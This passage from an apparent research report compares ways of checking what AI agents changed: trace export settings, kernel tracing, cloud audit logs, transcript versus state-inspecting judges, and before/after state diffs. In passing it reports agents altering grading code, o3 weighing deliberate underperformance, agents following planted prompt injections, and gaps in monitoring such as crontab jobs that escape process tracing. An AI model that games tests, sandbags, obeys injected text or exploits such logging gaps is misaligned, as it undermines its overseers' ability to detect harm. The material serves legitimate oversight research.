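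Coding agents have similar settings. LangWatch, which sells monitoring software, lists four switches for Claude Code's export. They add the text of prompts, the details of tool calls (such as the command), the text that tools returned, and the full request and response of every model call. Without them, the export contains the tree of tool calls and usage figures such as tokens, cost and timing. The run of `tidy.py` would appear as a shell call that took three seconds. As of June 2026, Codex also exports the text of prompts only if the user opts in.

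There are sensible reasons for these defaults. The third Claude Code switch exports the contents of every file the agent reads, which could include payroll data or passwords. But if a developer builds a judge on the company's existing monitoring data without checking the switches, the judge may score agents mainly on how long their calls took.

An exported trace can also contain more than the main transcript. According to Anthropic, when trace export is on, a subagent's tool spans appear beneath the call that started the subagent, so one trace contains the whole chain of delegation. This feature was in beta as of May 2026. The trace would show that a subagent ran a shell command, but whether it included the command's text would still depend on the switches.

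### Logs that other systems keep

The agent's records begin with the actions it requested, but the operating system, the network and the cloud service can log what programs did. Those logs can contain changes that neither the agent nor its harness detected.

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) combine a record of the messages between an agent and its language model with a record of events such as programs starting, files opening and network connections. They note that monitoring tools inside an agent's own software are easy to get around, because "a single shell command escapes their view". Their system uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, to record the events and to copy the messages after decryption.

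The difficult part is separating the agent's events from everything else on the machine, and AgentSight uses three clues to do this. It tracks which process started which, so if the agent starts a shell and the shell starts Python, it attributes Python's actions to the agent. It looks for events within 100–500 milliseconds of a model response. It also matches words in that response, such as file names and web addresses, with the arguments of later system calls. A second language model then reads the combined record and checks for anything suspicious.

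In one test, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. In speed tests with Claude Code, tracing added 0.4% to the running time when compiling a project and 4.9% when writing code, an average of 2.9% over three tasks.

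So AgentSight causes little slowdown. It is less clear how reliably it assigns events to the right agent, because Zheng and colleagues report case studies but no rate of missed or wrong links. The process tree can also miss an agent's actions. If an agent adds a job to `crontab`, the system's scheduler starts that job later, outside the agent's tree. And a tracer records only the operations it is set up to watch. The examples that Zheng and colleagues name cover opening files, making connections and starting programs. On Linux, deleting a file uses a separate operation, usually `unlinkat`, so a tracer must watch that too to record the loss of the survey.

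Network logs take fewer resources to collect, and firewall alerts revealed that one AI company's training run had gone wrong. But an ordinary network log of an encrypted connection contains the address, the time and the amount of data, not the request. It would show that `tidy.py` contacted Amazon's storage service, but the script would also have done that to upload a harmless file.

Only the cloud provider's audit log can show what the request did. AWS CloudTrail, which records activity in Amazon's cloud, logs management events, such as a change to a bucket's access rules, by default. It logs data events, such as reading or deleting a single object in a bucket, only if the customer turns them on and pays for them. With the default settings, CloudTrail would record the new rule for `plans`, but it would not have recorded the deletion of the 40 drafts if they had been in the bucket instead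 of on the architect's computer.

Google Cloud similarly always writes Admin Activity logs, which cover changes to the configuration of resources. Data Access logs, which cover reading and changing users' data, are off by default for almost every service except the database BigQuery. The deletions and overwrites in the previous section are mostly changes to data, so most of them would be logged only if the customer had turned on Data Access logs.

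An audit log can have gaps even when it is switched on. In 2025, for example, Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log failed for a time to record some instances of the assistant using a file.

### Tying an event to one agent

An audit log usually records which account took an action, but not which person or program was using the account. If the architect's agent uses the architect's credentials, CloudTrail's entry for the new access rule will name the architect. The architect may have been working in the same account at the same time, from the same computer and internet address. A judge has to decide whether the agent or the architect made the change, and the timing may be the only clue.

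Some harnesses leave marks that help identify an agent's actions. Claude Code sets the variable `CLAUDECODE` to 1 in the programs it starts, so a script can detect that an agent is running it and record that in its own log. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, extensions for code editors also set the variable in the editors' built-in terminals, so a command that a person types there has the same mark. Codex can add a line to its commits that lists it as co-author, but the user can turn this off, and the line doesn't cover other kinds of writes.

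A more reliable solution is to give the agent its own account or, on Amazon's cloud, its own role with a different session name for each run. The session name appears in the audit log, so a developer can collect every entry from one run. Developers have to set this up before the run, because they can't add the missing identity to the log afterward. It also doesn't work for services that only let a person log in.

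### What the developer puts in the judge's prompt

The developer may collect all these records and still give the judge very few of them. If the agent clicks through web pages, the judge may get every action, only the last screenshot, or written captions of the screenshots. The last screenshot might show a page with the message "Settings saved", when the setting itself appeared two pages earlier. A caption contains less information than its screenshot, because the model that wrote it had to select which parts of the screen to describe. A caption such as "The user's sharing settings" would leave out whether a folder was public.

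The background to a run also affects how a judge reads its log. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions are often spread over the test, the agent's software and the model provider, so even reconstructing what the agent was told can take work. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, works through a test in which agents attempted 40 hacking challenges. Interpreting the logs required knowing how the tasks were set up, what software the agents had, and that the agents knew they were solving security tasks but were not told explicitly that this was an evaluation. An outside judge reading the same commands without this background might well report an attack.

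In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) makes a similar argument about access rights. A judge that reads a trace can't verify that a document was off limits to a user at a certain time unless it also has the access policy, the event log and the documents' dates. In one case, two leading models scored a plausible answer 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. Flynt's program, which compares the agent's recorded searches with written requirements, gave it 0.000. This is a single case from the program's developer, and it concerns what an agent read, not what it changed. But the argument also applies to writes, because a judge can't tell whether the agent made `plans` public unless it knows whether `plans` was already public.

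The question in the prompt also limits the judge's answer. For the architect's task, Chong and colleagues might write the grading notes "Agent should clear out the drafts" and "Agent should give the client access to the plans". The run satisfies both, and neither prompts the judge to check what else was in the folder or who else can see the plans. One of their measures, which rewards early progress, also assumes that an agent can't undo a completed subgoal. An agent would break that assumption if it switched on a phone's Wi-Fi and later accidentally switched it off.

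A developer can also tell the judge what each tool is able to change. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's author label whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems. Codex has settings that allow or block tools according to two of these labels.

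*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) identifies several problems with the labels. The labels are only advisory under the protocol, so nothing guarantees that they are accurate. They often don't reach the model, because the tool description it receives contains only a name, an explanation and a list of parameters. The paper also cites a census of 98,291 tools by Trofimov and Novikov, who found that the labels are common but too coarse to describe what a call does. In the architect's run, for example, the agent used a general shell tool, which an honest author would have to label as possibly destructive. The label would be the same whether the agent listed a folder or ran `tidy.py`.

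Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office in which each tool declares much more. A tool for moving a calendar event, for instance, declares which event it reads and changes. A program can then replay a run and check that the agent asked before every irreversible action, did not repeat a write that would have a second effect, and read the current data before changing it. In the test runs of one small model, the program used no judge or human labels and counted 94 cases in which the model deleted something or sent a message without the user's confirmation. Requiring the agent to read first would also help a judge who has only the transcript, because the old value would appear there before the agent replaced it.

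This method depends on every tool doing exactly what it is declared to do. That is true in a simulated office with 18 tools, but not in a system like ServiceNow, which has thousands of business rules.

### One run under four logging settings

The table uses the architect's run again, in which `tidy.py` printed only "Tidy complete." Starting with the third, each setting adds a source to those in the setting above it.

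| Logging setting | What the judge reads | What a careful judge could conclude | What it still could not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported trace without content | One shell call of three seconds, with token counts | The agent ran a command | Which command it was, and whether it changed anything |
| Full transcript | The request, `python tidy.py`, "Tidy complete." and the closing message | The agent ran a script without opening it | What the script deleted or shared |
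| Transcript and operating-system trace | Also 40 deletions with file names, and a connection to Amazon's storage service | The script deleted `survey-signed.pdf` and 39 other files | Whether another copy exists, and what the script changed in the cloud |
| Transcript, operating-system trace and cloud audit log, with a separate identity for the agent | Also the new access rule and the agent's session name | The script opened `plans` to everybody, although the architect mentioned only the client | What the survey contained, and whether a stranger has read the plans |

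A judge with the full transcript can fairly criticise the agent for running a script it had not read, but the same criticism applies to a run in which the script deleted 40 worthless drafts and shared the plans only with the client. Letting the judge answer "cannot tell" would at least show the developer which runs need more evidence.

The developer could easily improve the second setting by adding the text of `tidy.py`, which contains the sharing rule. The judge could then see that the script makes `plans` public. The judge still would not learn that the survey was lost, because the code might only contain a rule to delete everything in `drafts` older than 90 days, without naming the files.

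In the third setting, the descriptive file name also helps the judge. If the survey had been called `scan0043.pdf`, the trace would still record its deletion, but the judge would have no reason to think it mattered. Only a copy or snapshot from before the run could show what was in the file.

The last setting depends on tracing that records deletions, an audit log of changes to access rules, and a separate identity for the agent. Only the audit log is on by default in Amazon's cloud, so somebody has to set up the other two before the agent starts.

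### What logs reveal that scores hide

Kirgis and colleagues argue that developers should read logs even when they have a good check of the outcome. Their main case is the airline part of τ-bench, where they examined runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. Language-model judges then read the full prompt, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, without being told the score, and people checked the results.

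They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Their score, pass^5, estimates the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. When they left out the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 across the models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

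The increase doesn't prove that the agents would have passed corrected versions of the tasks. Part of the search started from tasks that nearly all agents failed, and removing such tasks is bound to raise the average. But the errors themselves are well supported, because people checked them and Kirgis and colleagues later found that another group had already reported many of the same problems. Even a state check as carefully built as τ-bench's can therefore be wrong, and reading logs is one way to find its errors.

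The logs also showed differences between failures that count equally in the score. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but the customer talked GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often. A database check marks a run as failed whether the agent wrongly pays out money or does nothing, though the difference would matter a great deal to an airline.

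Kirgis and colleagues collected further examples from other tests. Some agents raised their scores by finding the answers online or changing the code that graded them. OpenAI's model o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test but then answered honestly, so the thought appeared only in its reasoning. The logs included all of this because the tools or the model had produced text about it. The findings support reading the whole log instead of only the score, but they can't show how many changes the logs left out.

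### The costs of fuller logs

Fuller logs also create risks. A log of everything an agent read and wrote is another copy of the company's data, and the people with access to it may not have permission to see the originals. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to object that publishing logs could compromise privacy, reveal trade secrets, and let test answers end up in later training data. They recommend removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

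Removing details from a log can also remove evidence. If a program replaces every bank account number with the word "redacted", a judge cannot see that an agent swapped one supplier's number for another. Replacing each number with its own code, such as "account A" and "account B", would protect the numbers and keep the change visible.

Larger logs are also more expensive to judge. In one of AgentSight's tests, six coding agents working together produced 3,153 events, even after the system merged related ones. A full transcript can run to a million tokens, and a developer refining a judge's instructions may need the judge to read it several times. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this can be expensive, but argue that a developer learns more from reading a few logs closely than from spending the same money on extra runs. They also argue that a model can competently judge a task it could not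 do itself, since looking for a particular behaviour in a text is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is plausible for behaviour recorded explicitly in the log, although the judge has more chances to miss something in a longer log.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. An agent that tidies an architect's files would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 does not require a record of every file or database row that a system changes, so a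 provider could comply and still have no entry for a lost survey.

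## Tests of judges that read the transcript against judges that inspect the state

Researchers can measure how much a transcript judge misses by scoring the same runs with a second judge that inspects the environment. Setia and colleagues built three judges with the same model, definition of harm and reasoning setting, so that only the evidence differed. The transcript judge reads the task, the agent's tool calls and its closing message, and answers in a single model call. The state judge inspects the environment with read-only tools and never receives the transcript. The combined judge has both the tools and the transcript.

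The state judge first proposes what would be true of the environment if the agent had done harm, then checks whether it is true. If it can't find the evidence it needs, it can decline to give a verdict.

### The runs and the correct answers

The runs came from three environments. In the shell environment, an agent works at a Linux command line. In the browser environment, it works with web pages and a browser profile with saved passwords and payment cards. The tasks for both come from DecodingTrust-Arena, a collection designed to make agents do harm, such as copying a user's private files. Setia and colleagues rewrote many of the instructions so that the agent would cause the same harm by another route, such as saving the stolen files in a different folder.

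The third environment, OS-Harm, consists of 150 recorded runs on a desktop computer. In some, the user asks for something harmful. Others contain a prompt injection, which is text planted in a document or web page to redirect the agent. In the rest, the user means well and the agent may do damage by mistake.

For the shell and browser runs, the correct answers came from a separate check that had full access to the environment and did not use any judge's verdict. It determined whether the harm had occurred, which favours a judge that looks for changes. For OS-Harm, people labelled the runs by reading the trajectories, and they could label a run harmful because of what the agent tried to do, even if nothing changed. This favours a judge that reads what the agent did.

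OS-Harm also has no live computers to inspect. Its state judge reads recordings of each screen and the files that were on the machine at the start, and its transcript judge gets a caption of the final screen. The two judges' evidence overlaps more in OS-Harm than in the other environments.

### What each judge caught

There were 127 harmful runs on which both the transcript judge and the state judge gave a verdict.

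| | Shell | Browser | OS-Harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 44 | 22 | 61 | 127 |
| Caught by both judges | 28 | 5 | 33 | 66 |
| Caught by the state judge alone | 11 | 16 | 6 | 33 |
| Caught by the transcript judge alone | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Caught by neither | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| Transcript judge's total | 30 (68%) | 5 (23%) | 41 (67%) | 76 (60%) |
| State judge's total | 39 (89%) | 21 (95%) | 39 (64%) | 99 (78%) |
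| Caught by at least one judge | 41 (93%) | 21 (95%) | 47 (77%) | 109 (86%) |

Flagging a run whenever either judge reported harm would have caught 86% of the harmful runs, against 60% with the transcript judge alone and 78% with the state judge alone. Setia and colleagues call this method the union of the two judges. They note that two other projects, OS-Sentinel and SABER, combined rules about the environment with a model's judgement in the same way. In SABER, the model caught 30% of the harmful runs that the rules had missed.

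The overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of environments, because the state judge was far ahead in the browser and the transcript judge was slightly ahead on OS-Harm. The transcript judge caught all 12 of OS-Harm's successful prompt injections, and the state judge caught 9. The closest match to accidental side effects is the set of 8 OS-Harm runs in which the agent did harm that nobody had asked for. The transcript judge caught 4 of these and the state judge caught 3, so access to the recorded screens gave no advantage there, although 8 runs are too few to be conclusive.

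### Harms that only the state judge caught

Nearly half of the 33 harms in this group happened in the browser, where a transcript often shows only that the agent clicked or typed. In 12 browser runs, the agent damaged data saved in the user's profile. The transcript judge caught none of them, and the state judge caught 11. They include the decoy payment card described earlier, which the state judge could find by opening the profile.

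In the shell runs, by contrast, the transcript usually contains the complete command. One original instruction is to copy Alice's access log to `/tmp/stolen_user_data`, and a rewritten version changes only the destination. With the original instructions, each judge caught seven of eight runs. With the destination changed, the transcript judge caught four of eight and the state judge caught all eight. The transcript judge probably relied on hints like the folder name `stolen_user_data`, which makes the harm hard to overlook.

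In such a run, the copy appears in the transcript but the judge misjudged it, so 33 is too high a count of changes absent from the transcript. The published results sort the disagreements by which judge was right and do not record whether the transcript contained the change.

The wording of the task may explain some of the misjudgements. In a separate test, Setia and colleagues had an agent run the same harmful commands under five instructions. When the instruction asked for a short confirmation that the operation had completed as specified, the transcript judge caught 4 of 6 runs. When the instruction also described an isolated lab, a lead security engineer in charge and full authorisation, it caught only 1 of 6. The state judge caught all 6 in both conditions.

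With so few runs, the drop could easily be chance (p = 0.24). However, the judge's written reasons are consistent with a real effect. Phrases such as "as instructed" appeared in 16 of its 31 misses in the shell and browser runs, but in 1 of its 35 correct reports of harm. This was a keyword count, and nobody checked by hand whether the phrases had decided the verdicts.

Most of these runs also involve an agent that carries out a harmful instruction, while the invoices in the disk example disappeared during a harmless task. Two of the shell runs are more like the disk example, because their instructions sound innocent and the harm is a side effect. The state judge caught one of these two runs, and the transcript judge caught neither.

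### What a transcript shows and the state does not

Eight of the ten harms that only the transcript judge caught were OS-Harm runs in which the agent complied with a harmful instruction but left the computer unchanged, so a judge that looks for damage would find none. Three were prompt injections.

Suppose an agent follows an instruction hidden in a web page and tries to send a payroll file to a stranger, but the mail server rejects the message. The mailbox then looks the same as if the agent had ignored the instruction. The transcript contains the attempt, which a developer would want to know about because the next server might accept the message. A transcript can also show that the agent refused, asked for permission first, or intended something worse than it achieved, none of which necessarily changes the environment.

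The other two transcript-only catches were shell runs, and one of them is doubtful. Its label is that the agent tampered with `/etc/hosts`, a file that lists the network addresses of certain websites. All the judges with access to the environment reported that the suspicious entries were there before the agent started, and the separate check's evidence supports this. Setia and colleagues kept the label but acknowledge that it looks wrong.

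A transcript can also help a judge interpret what it finds in the environment. In the run with the deleted documents, as in the keylogger run discussed earlier, only the combined judge caught the harm. The transcript contained the `rm` command, but the transcript judge did not report harm. The union would have missed the harm in both runs, because it catches harm only if at least one of its two judges does.

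### One judge with both kinds of evidence

Those two runs support giving one judge both the transcript and access to the state. But Setia and colleagues recommend two separate judges, mainly because the combined judge investigated less. On the same 150 OS-Harm runs, the combined judge made an average of 12.6 tool calls, 7.4 of which gathered evidence, while the state judge made 24.1, 18.5 of which gathered evidence. Both judges had the same budget, so the combined judge was not forced to stop sooner. In one browser run involving a payment card, the state judge found the harm, but the combined judge called the run harmless.

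A judge with a transcript has less to look up, so fewer calls are not necessarily a fault. The results also do not show that the combined judge was less accurate overall. It missed more harms than the state judge in the browser (2 against 1) but fewer on OS-Harm (19 against 22). The paper's abstract describes it as missing more harms than the state judge, which the detailed results support only in the browser.

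The comparison with the union is somewhat stronger. The union caught one more harm than the combined judge did in the shell, one more in the browser and five more on OS-Harm (47 against 42). On OS-Harm it raised about as many false alarms (15 against 14), but a lead of five runs out of 61 is still narrow.

These figures come from versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fairly small model. Setia and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1 on half of OS-Harm, which included 30 harmful runs. The transcript judge caught 20, the state judge 18 and the combined judge 23. Their counts imply that the union of the two separate judges would have caught 25. The state judge did especially badly on prompt injections, catching 1 of 6, while the transcript judge caught 5 and the combined judge all 6. The results with both models therefore give some support for using both kinds of evidence, but only weak support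 for keeping the judges separate.

### False alarms, missing verdicts and cost

On OS-Harm's 86 harmless runs, the transcript judge raised 6 false alarms, the state judge 14, and the union 15. Compared with the transcript judge alone, the union caught 6 more harmful runs and raised 9 more false alarms.

That trade-off looks reasonable on OS-Harm, where about two in five runs were harmful, but harm should be much rarer in ordinary use. If 100 of every 10,000 runs were harmful and the OS-Harm rates still held, the union would flag about 77 harmful runs and 1,730 harmless ones. The transcript judge would flag about 67 harmful runs and 690 harmless ones. Since every flagged run would need review, the union would require more than twice as many reviews to find about ten more harmful runs.

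The state judge raised no false alarms in the browser, but it gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless browser runs. In most of these, it repeated the same lookup until the test program stopped it. It gave a verdict on every harmful browser run, so it had trouble deciding only that nothing was wrong. A single damaged record proves harm, but a judge that finds no damage has to decide when it has looked in enough places. The shell environment provides almost no evidence on this because only one of its runs was harmless.

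Setia and colleagues suggest sending a run to a person when the two judges disagree. On OS-Harm, the judges agreed on 84% of runs, and their shared verdict was wrong in 15% of those. Treating a run as harmful whenever either judge flagged it would give the wrong verdict on 20% of all runs. But the person would never see the 14 harmful runs that both judges passed.

Cost depends mostly on the model. The 51 cents per run mentioned earlier was for a state judge using GPT-4.1. With DeepSeek, the state judge cost less than 4 cents per OS-Harm run, about 1.7 times as much as the combined judge. Even so, Setia and colleagues don't recommend the state judge for continuous monitoring. They would run it once over a set of test tasks, see which harms the scripted checks miss, and write new scripts for those. The scripts supplied with the tasks caught only 8 of the 44 shell harms, because most of the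 rewritten instructions moved the harm to places the scripts didn't check.

All of these results come from small samples. Each shell and browser case ran once, each environment used a single agent model, and nobody reran the judges to see whether their verdicts would change. Most of the harms were also designed for a test, so the share that a transcript judge misses here doesn't estimate the share it would miss in normal work.

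### When the judge passes a run and a script finds damage

*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) allows a narrower comparison on a larger set of tasks, with a script written for each task in place of the state judge. It tested agents on 356 tasks with a real command line, file system and browser, and with local copies of websites for sharing files and managing code. Other language models played colleagues and customers, some of whom tried to manipulate the agent. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public.

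After each run, a script checks the environment for a particular unsafe outcome, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. GPT-4.1 separately reads the agent's thoughts and actions and chooses one of four labels: safe, unsafe and completed, unsafe but incomplete, or failed before any danger arose. Vijayvargiya and colleagues define disagreement in one direction only, as the percentage of tasks in which the judge calls the run safe but the script finds harm.

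The disagreement rates ranged from 5.7% to 15.0% across seven agent models from 2024 and 2025. They look low partly because they include the runs with no damage to miss. The last column of the table instead divides each disagreement rate by the percentage of runs in which the script found harm. This assumes that the published rates all cover the same runs, those in which the agent reached the dangerous part of the task.

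| Agent model | Judge finds unsafe behaviour | Script finds harm | Judge says safe, script finds harm | Share of the script's finds that the judge called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 15.0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 9.2% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 13.8% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 6.9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 6.7% | 20% |
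| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 6.6% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 5.7% | 17% |

The judge thus labeled between a sixth and a third of the damaging runs as safe. Many of these errors came from tasks involving security settings and passwords or keys.

For five of the seven models, the judge nevertheless flagged many more runs than the scripts did, partly because it has a broader task. A script detects only the outcomes that its author thought of, while the judge can also flag the agent's reasoning or abusive text in a message. If an agent tries to share a confidential document but can't log in to the website, the script finds nothing, but the judge can still label the attempt unsafe.

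For Claude Sonnet 4, the judge and the scripts flagged the same percentage of runs, but some of the runs differed. The judge passed 15% of runs in which a script found harm, so it must have flagged an equal number in which the script found none. A developer who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the two methods agreed on every run. The scripts also found harm more often in runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 than in runs by the other models, perhaps because more capable agents complete more of the unsafe actions they start.

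False alarms probably don't account for most of the judge's extra flags. Two experts labelled 100 of GPT-4o's runs and found unsafe behaviour in 72% of them, while the judge, GPT-4.1, found it in 36%. The judge often missed cases in which the agent carried out an unsafe request through tool calls without agreeing to it in words. It also tended to treat a run as having failed before any danger arose if there was a login problem or tool error, even when the agent had recovered.

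### How much tools help a judge

*AJ-Bench* measures how access to the environment affects a judge that already has the transcript. Its judges decide whether the agent completed its task, not whether it did harm. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs, covering web search, files and databases, and office programs. For all but the web search tasks, the test program rebuilds the final state by repeating the agent's recorded actions, and the judge can then explore the result. Replaying works only if the same actions have the same effects again, so the benchmark excludes office tasks whose final state was unstable.

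The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and given here on a scale from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds.

Because of the cost, the developers gave tools to only two judge models. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3, an average gain of 13 points on a 100-point scale. The gains were largest for PowerPoint tasks (31 and 25 points) and smallest for PostgreSQL tasks (2 and 6 points). This fits the difference between the browser and the shell in the tests by Setia and colleagues, since clicks in a slide editor reveal less about the resulting state than a database command does.

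The scores with tools are still modest. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 67 to 68 on the file and database runs, which are split roughly evenly between successes and failures. A judge that passed every run in an evenly split set would score about 67.

A strong model can partly compensate for missing access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the text alone, above GPT-5 mini with tools and slightly below DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools. The benchmark did not test Gemini 3 Pro with tools, so its results don't show how much the strongest judges would gain from them. Longer reasoning helped less than access. GPT-5 mini scored higher at medium effort than at low, but its score fell again at high effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same with and without extended reasoning. Allowing the judge more rounds of interaction with the environment raised its scores, most of all when the starting limit was low.

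### How well judges recognise side effects

A judge that can tell whether a task succeeded may still be poor at noticing what else the agent did. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents and had experts label whether the agent in each run succeeded, whether it repeated itself without progress, and whether it took unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects. An agent that bought several irrelevant products when the user wanted one would be marked as taking such actions, even if it also bought the right product.

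Lù and colleagues then asked language-model judges the same questions, giving them the agent's actions and reasoning along with the final page as a screenshot or structured text. Precision on the side-effect question was between 6.6% and 14.1%, so the experts had found no side effects in at least 85.9% of the runs that each judge flagged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest F1 on this question, 21.4, but scored 88 on the question about repetition.

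Part of the problem is that the experts rarely reported side effects. The published figures imply that they did so for 72 of the 1,106 runs used to test the judges, or 6.5%. When GPT-4o read the final page as text, it found 92% of these runs, but its precision was only 7.7%, compared with 6.5% for a judge that flagged every run. It must have flagged more than 800 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged fewer runs but missed more than half of those where the experts reported side effects. A reward based on either judge's answers would mostly penalize agents for side effects that the experts did not see.

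In a review of GPT-4o's errors, Lù and colleagues found that an agent's wording can sway a judge, which tends to accept the agent's account even when it is wrong. The judges tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models may well do better, since they could be less likely to accept a false account and read long transcripts more carefully.

The experts' answers have limits too. Two experts agreed about success 89% of the time, but Lù and colleagues report no such figure for side effects, which leave more room for opinion. The experts mostly worked from screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, and checked the environment itself when the screenshots were not enough. They looked for actions that seemed unnecessary and potentially harmful, but did not systematically search for what had changed. If a necessary click had silently deleted 40 records, they would probably have labeled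 the run as having no side effects, and a judge that passed it would have been marked correct.

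## Comparing the environment before and after a run

To search systematically for an agent's changes, a developer needs copies of the environment from before and after the run. A program can then list every difference between them without relying on what the agent or its tools reported.

### The procedure

1. Save the starting state, *s*₀.
2. Let the agent carry out its task.
3. Save the end state, *s*ₙ.
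4. Compute the state diff *D*, which lists every record that is new, missing or different in *s*ₙ.
5. Remove from *D* the changes that the task requested (*R*) and routine changes that don't matter (*N*), such as new timestamps.
6. Report what remains as side effects, and report any change in *R* that is not in *D* as unfinished work.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies this procedure to copies of the office services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The program saves every database table before and after the run and matches the rows by primary key, an identifier that stays the same when the rest of the row changes. A row is new if its key appears only after the run, deleted if its key appears only before the run, and modified if its key appears both times but the row's contents differ. In one of the 224 tasks, an agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's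 economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and tag the other. The diff should contain one deleted file and one new tag.

In the disk example from the first section, *D* would contain the folder `tmp`, the two build archives and `invoices.csv`. The fifth step is the difficult one. The administrator asked for free space, not for particular deletions, so somebody has to decide which files the agent may delete. If the developer's list allows only the build archives and the folder itself, the program reports the loss of `invoices.csv`.

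Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, describes a correct run with two terms from the theory of program specification. The **postcondition** is that the requested change happened. The **frame condition** is that nothing else changed. In the notation above:

- Postcondition: *R* ⊆ *D* (every requested change is in the diff).
- Frame condition: *D* ⊆ *R* ∪ *N* (every change in the diff is either requested or routine).

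When an agent's task is to free disk space, the check needs both a postcondition (enough space was freed) and a frame condition (nothing else changed). An agent that wiped the whole server would meet only the first, and an agent that did nothing would meet only the second.

### How benchmarks define a correct outcome

A test writer can save a complete copy of the correct end state or list the conditions that the end state must meet.

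τ-bench uses a complete copy. In one of its tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The only correct write is the return of the bottle. A run passes if the final database is identical to the one that this write produces, and if the agent's messages include the two amounts the customer asked about. Because every run starts from the same database, reaching the correct end state is equivalent to having exactly the correct diff.

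Pysklo and colleagues criticise τ-bench for not checking whether unrelated data changed. But the check that Yao and colleagues describe would catch such a change, because it requires the database to be identical to the correct one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses a different error. An agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires, leaves the same database as one that asks.

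*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, which also compares each run with one correct end state. It has 507 cases of customer service and staff support at five fictional companies, including a hotel group and a car insurer. The program first compares hashes, short codes computed from the contents of a database. If the hashes differ, it lists the fields and rows that are wrong, missing or extra.

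Li and colleagues examined 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. In 81% of the failures, the agent had made at least one state-changing call and ended with a message that presented the work as done. A very crude check that looked only for those two things would have passed these runs, though a language-model judge that read the whole transcript would presumably catch some of them. In 43% of the failures, the run left a change that the task did not call for, and in 25% an expected change was missing. A run can count in both groups.

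Comparing against a single correct end state is easy, but it limits which tasks can be used. Li and colleagues left out workflows that had several defensible resolutions. For example, if a customer would be equally happy with a refund or a replacement, at least two final database states are correct.

AppWorld instead checks each run against a set of conditions. According to a comparison of benchmarks in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), it has 750 tasks in nine simulated everyday apps, which agents operate by writing programs that call the apps' 457 functions. Each task comes with unit tests, small programs that check conditions such as which tables changed and whether a new record has the right value. Different outcomes can pass the same tests, but the tests can miss a side effect that no condition excludes.

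*Agent-Diff* checks the changes made during a run against a set of conditions. Each condition states the type of change, the table, the required field values and the expected number of records. The run fails if it makes a change that no condition covers, unless that change affects only fields on an ignore list. Whoever writes the conditions therefore has to anticipate every legitimate change, but not every possible side effect.

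A pass or fail verdict combines whether the agent made the requested changes and whether it left everything else as it should be. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports these separately, as a completion rate and a "misbehaving rate" based on the number of elements that should have stayed the same but did not. *ClawsBench* (2026), which compares databases in simulated office services, gives partial credit for unfinished work and deducts points for unsafe changes. Separate scores let a developer distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that finished the job but also deleted a colleague's calendar.

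### A payment request sent twice

Abrich tested whether AppWorld's conditions exclude side effects. One task asks the agent to request money through the payment app Venmo from coworkers who have not paid their share of a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last call, so one coworker received a second request and an extra notification. The faulty run passed all four of the task's tests.

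Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each owe $30 (the names and amounts are invented). The faulty run creates four requests:

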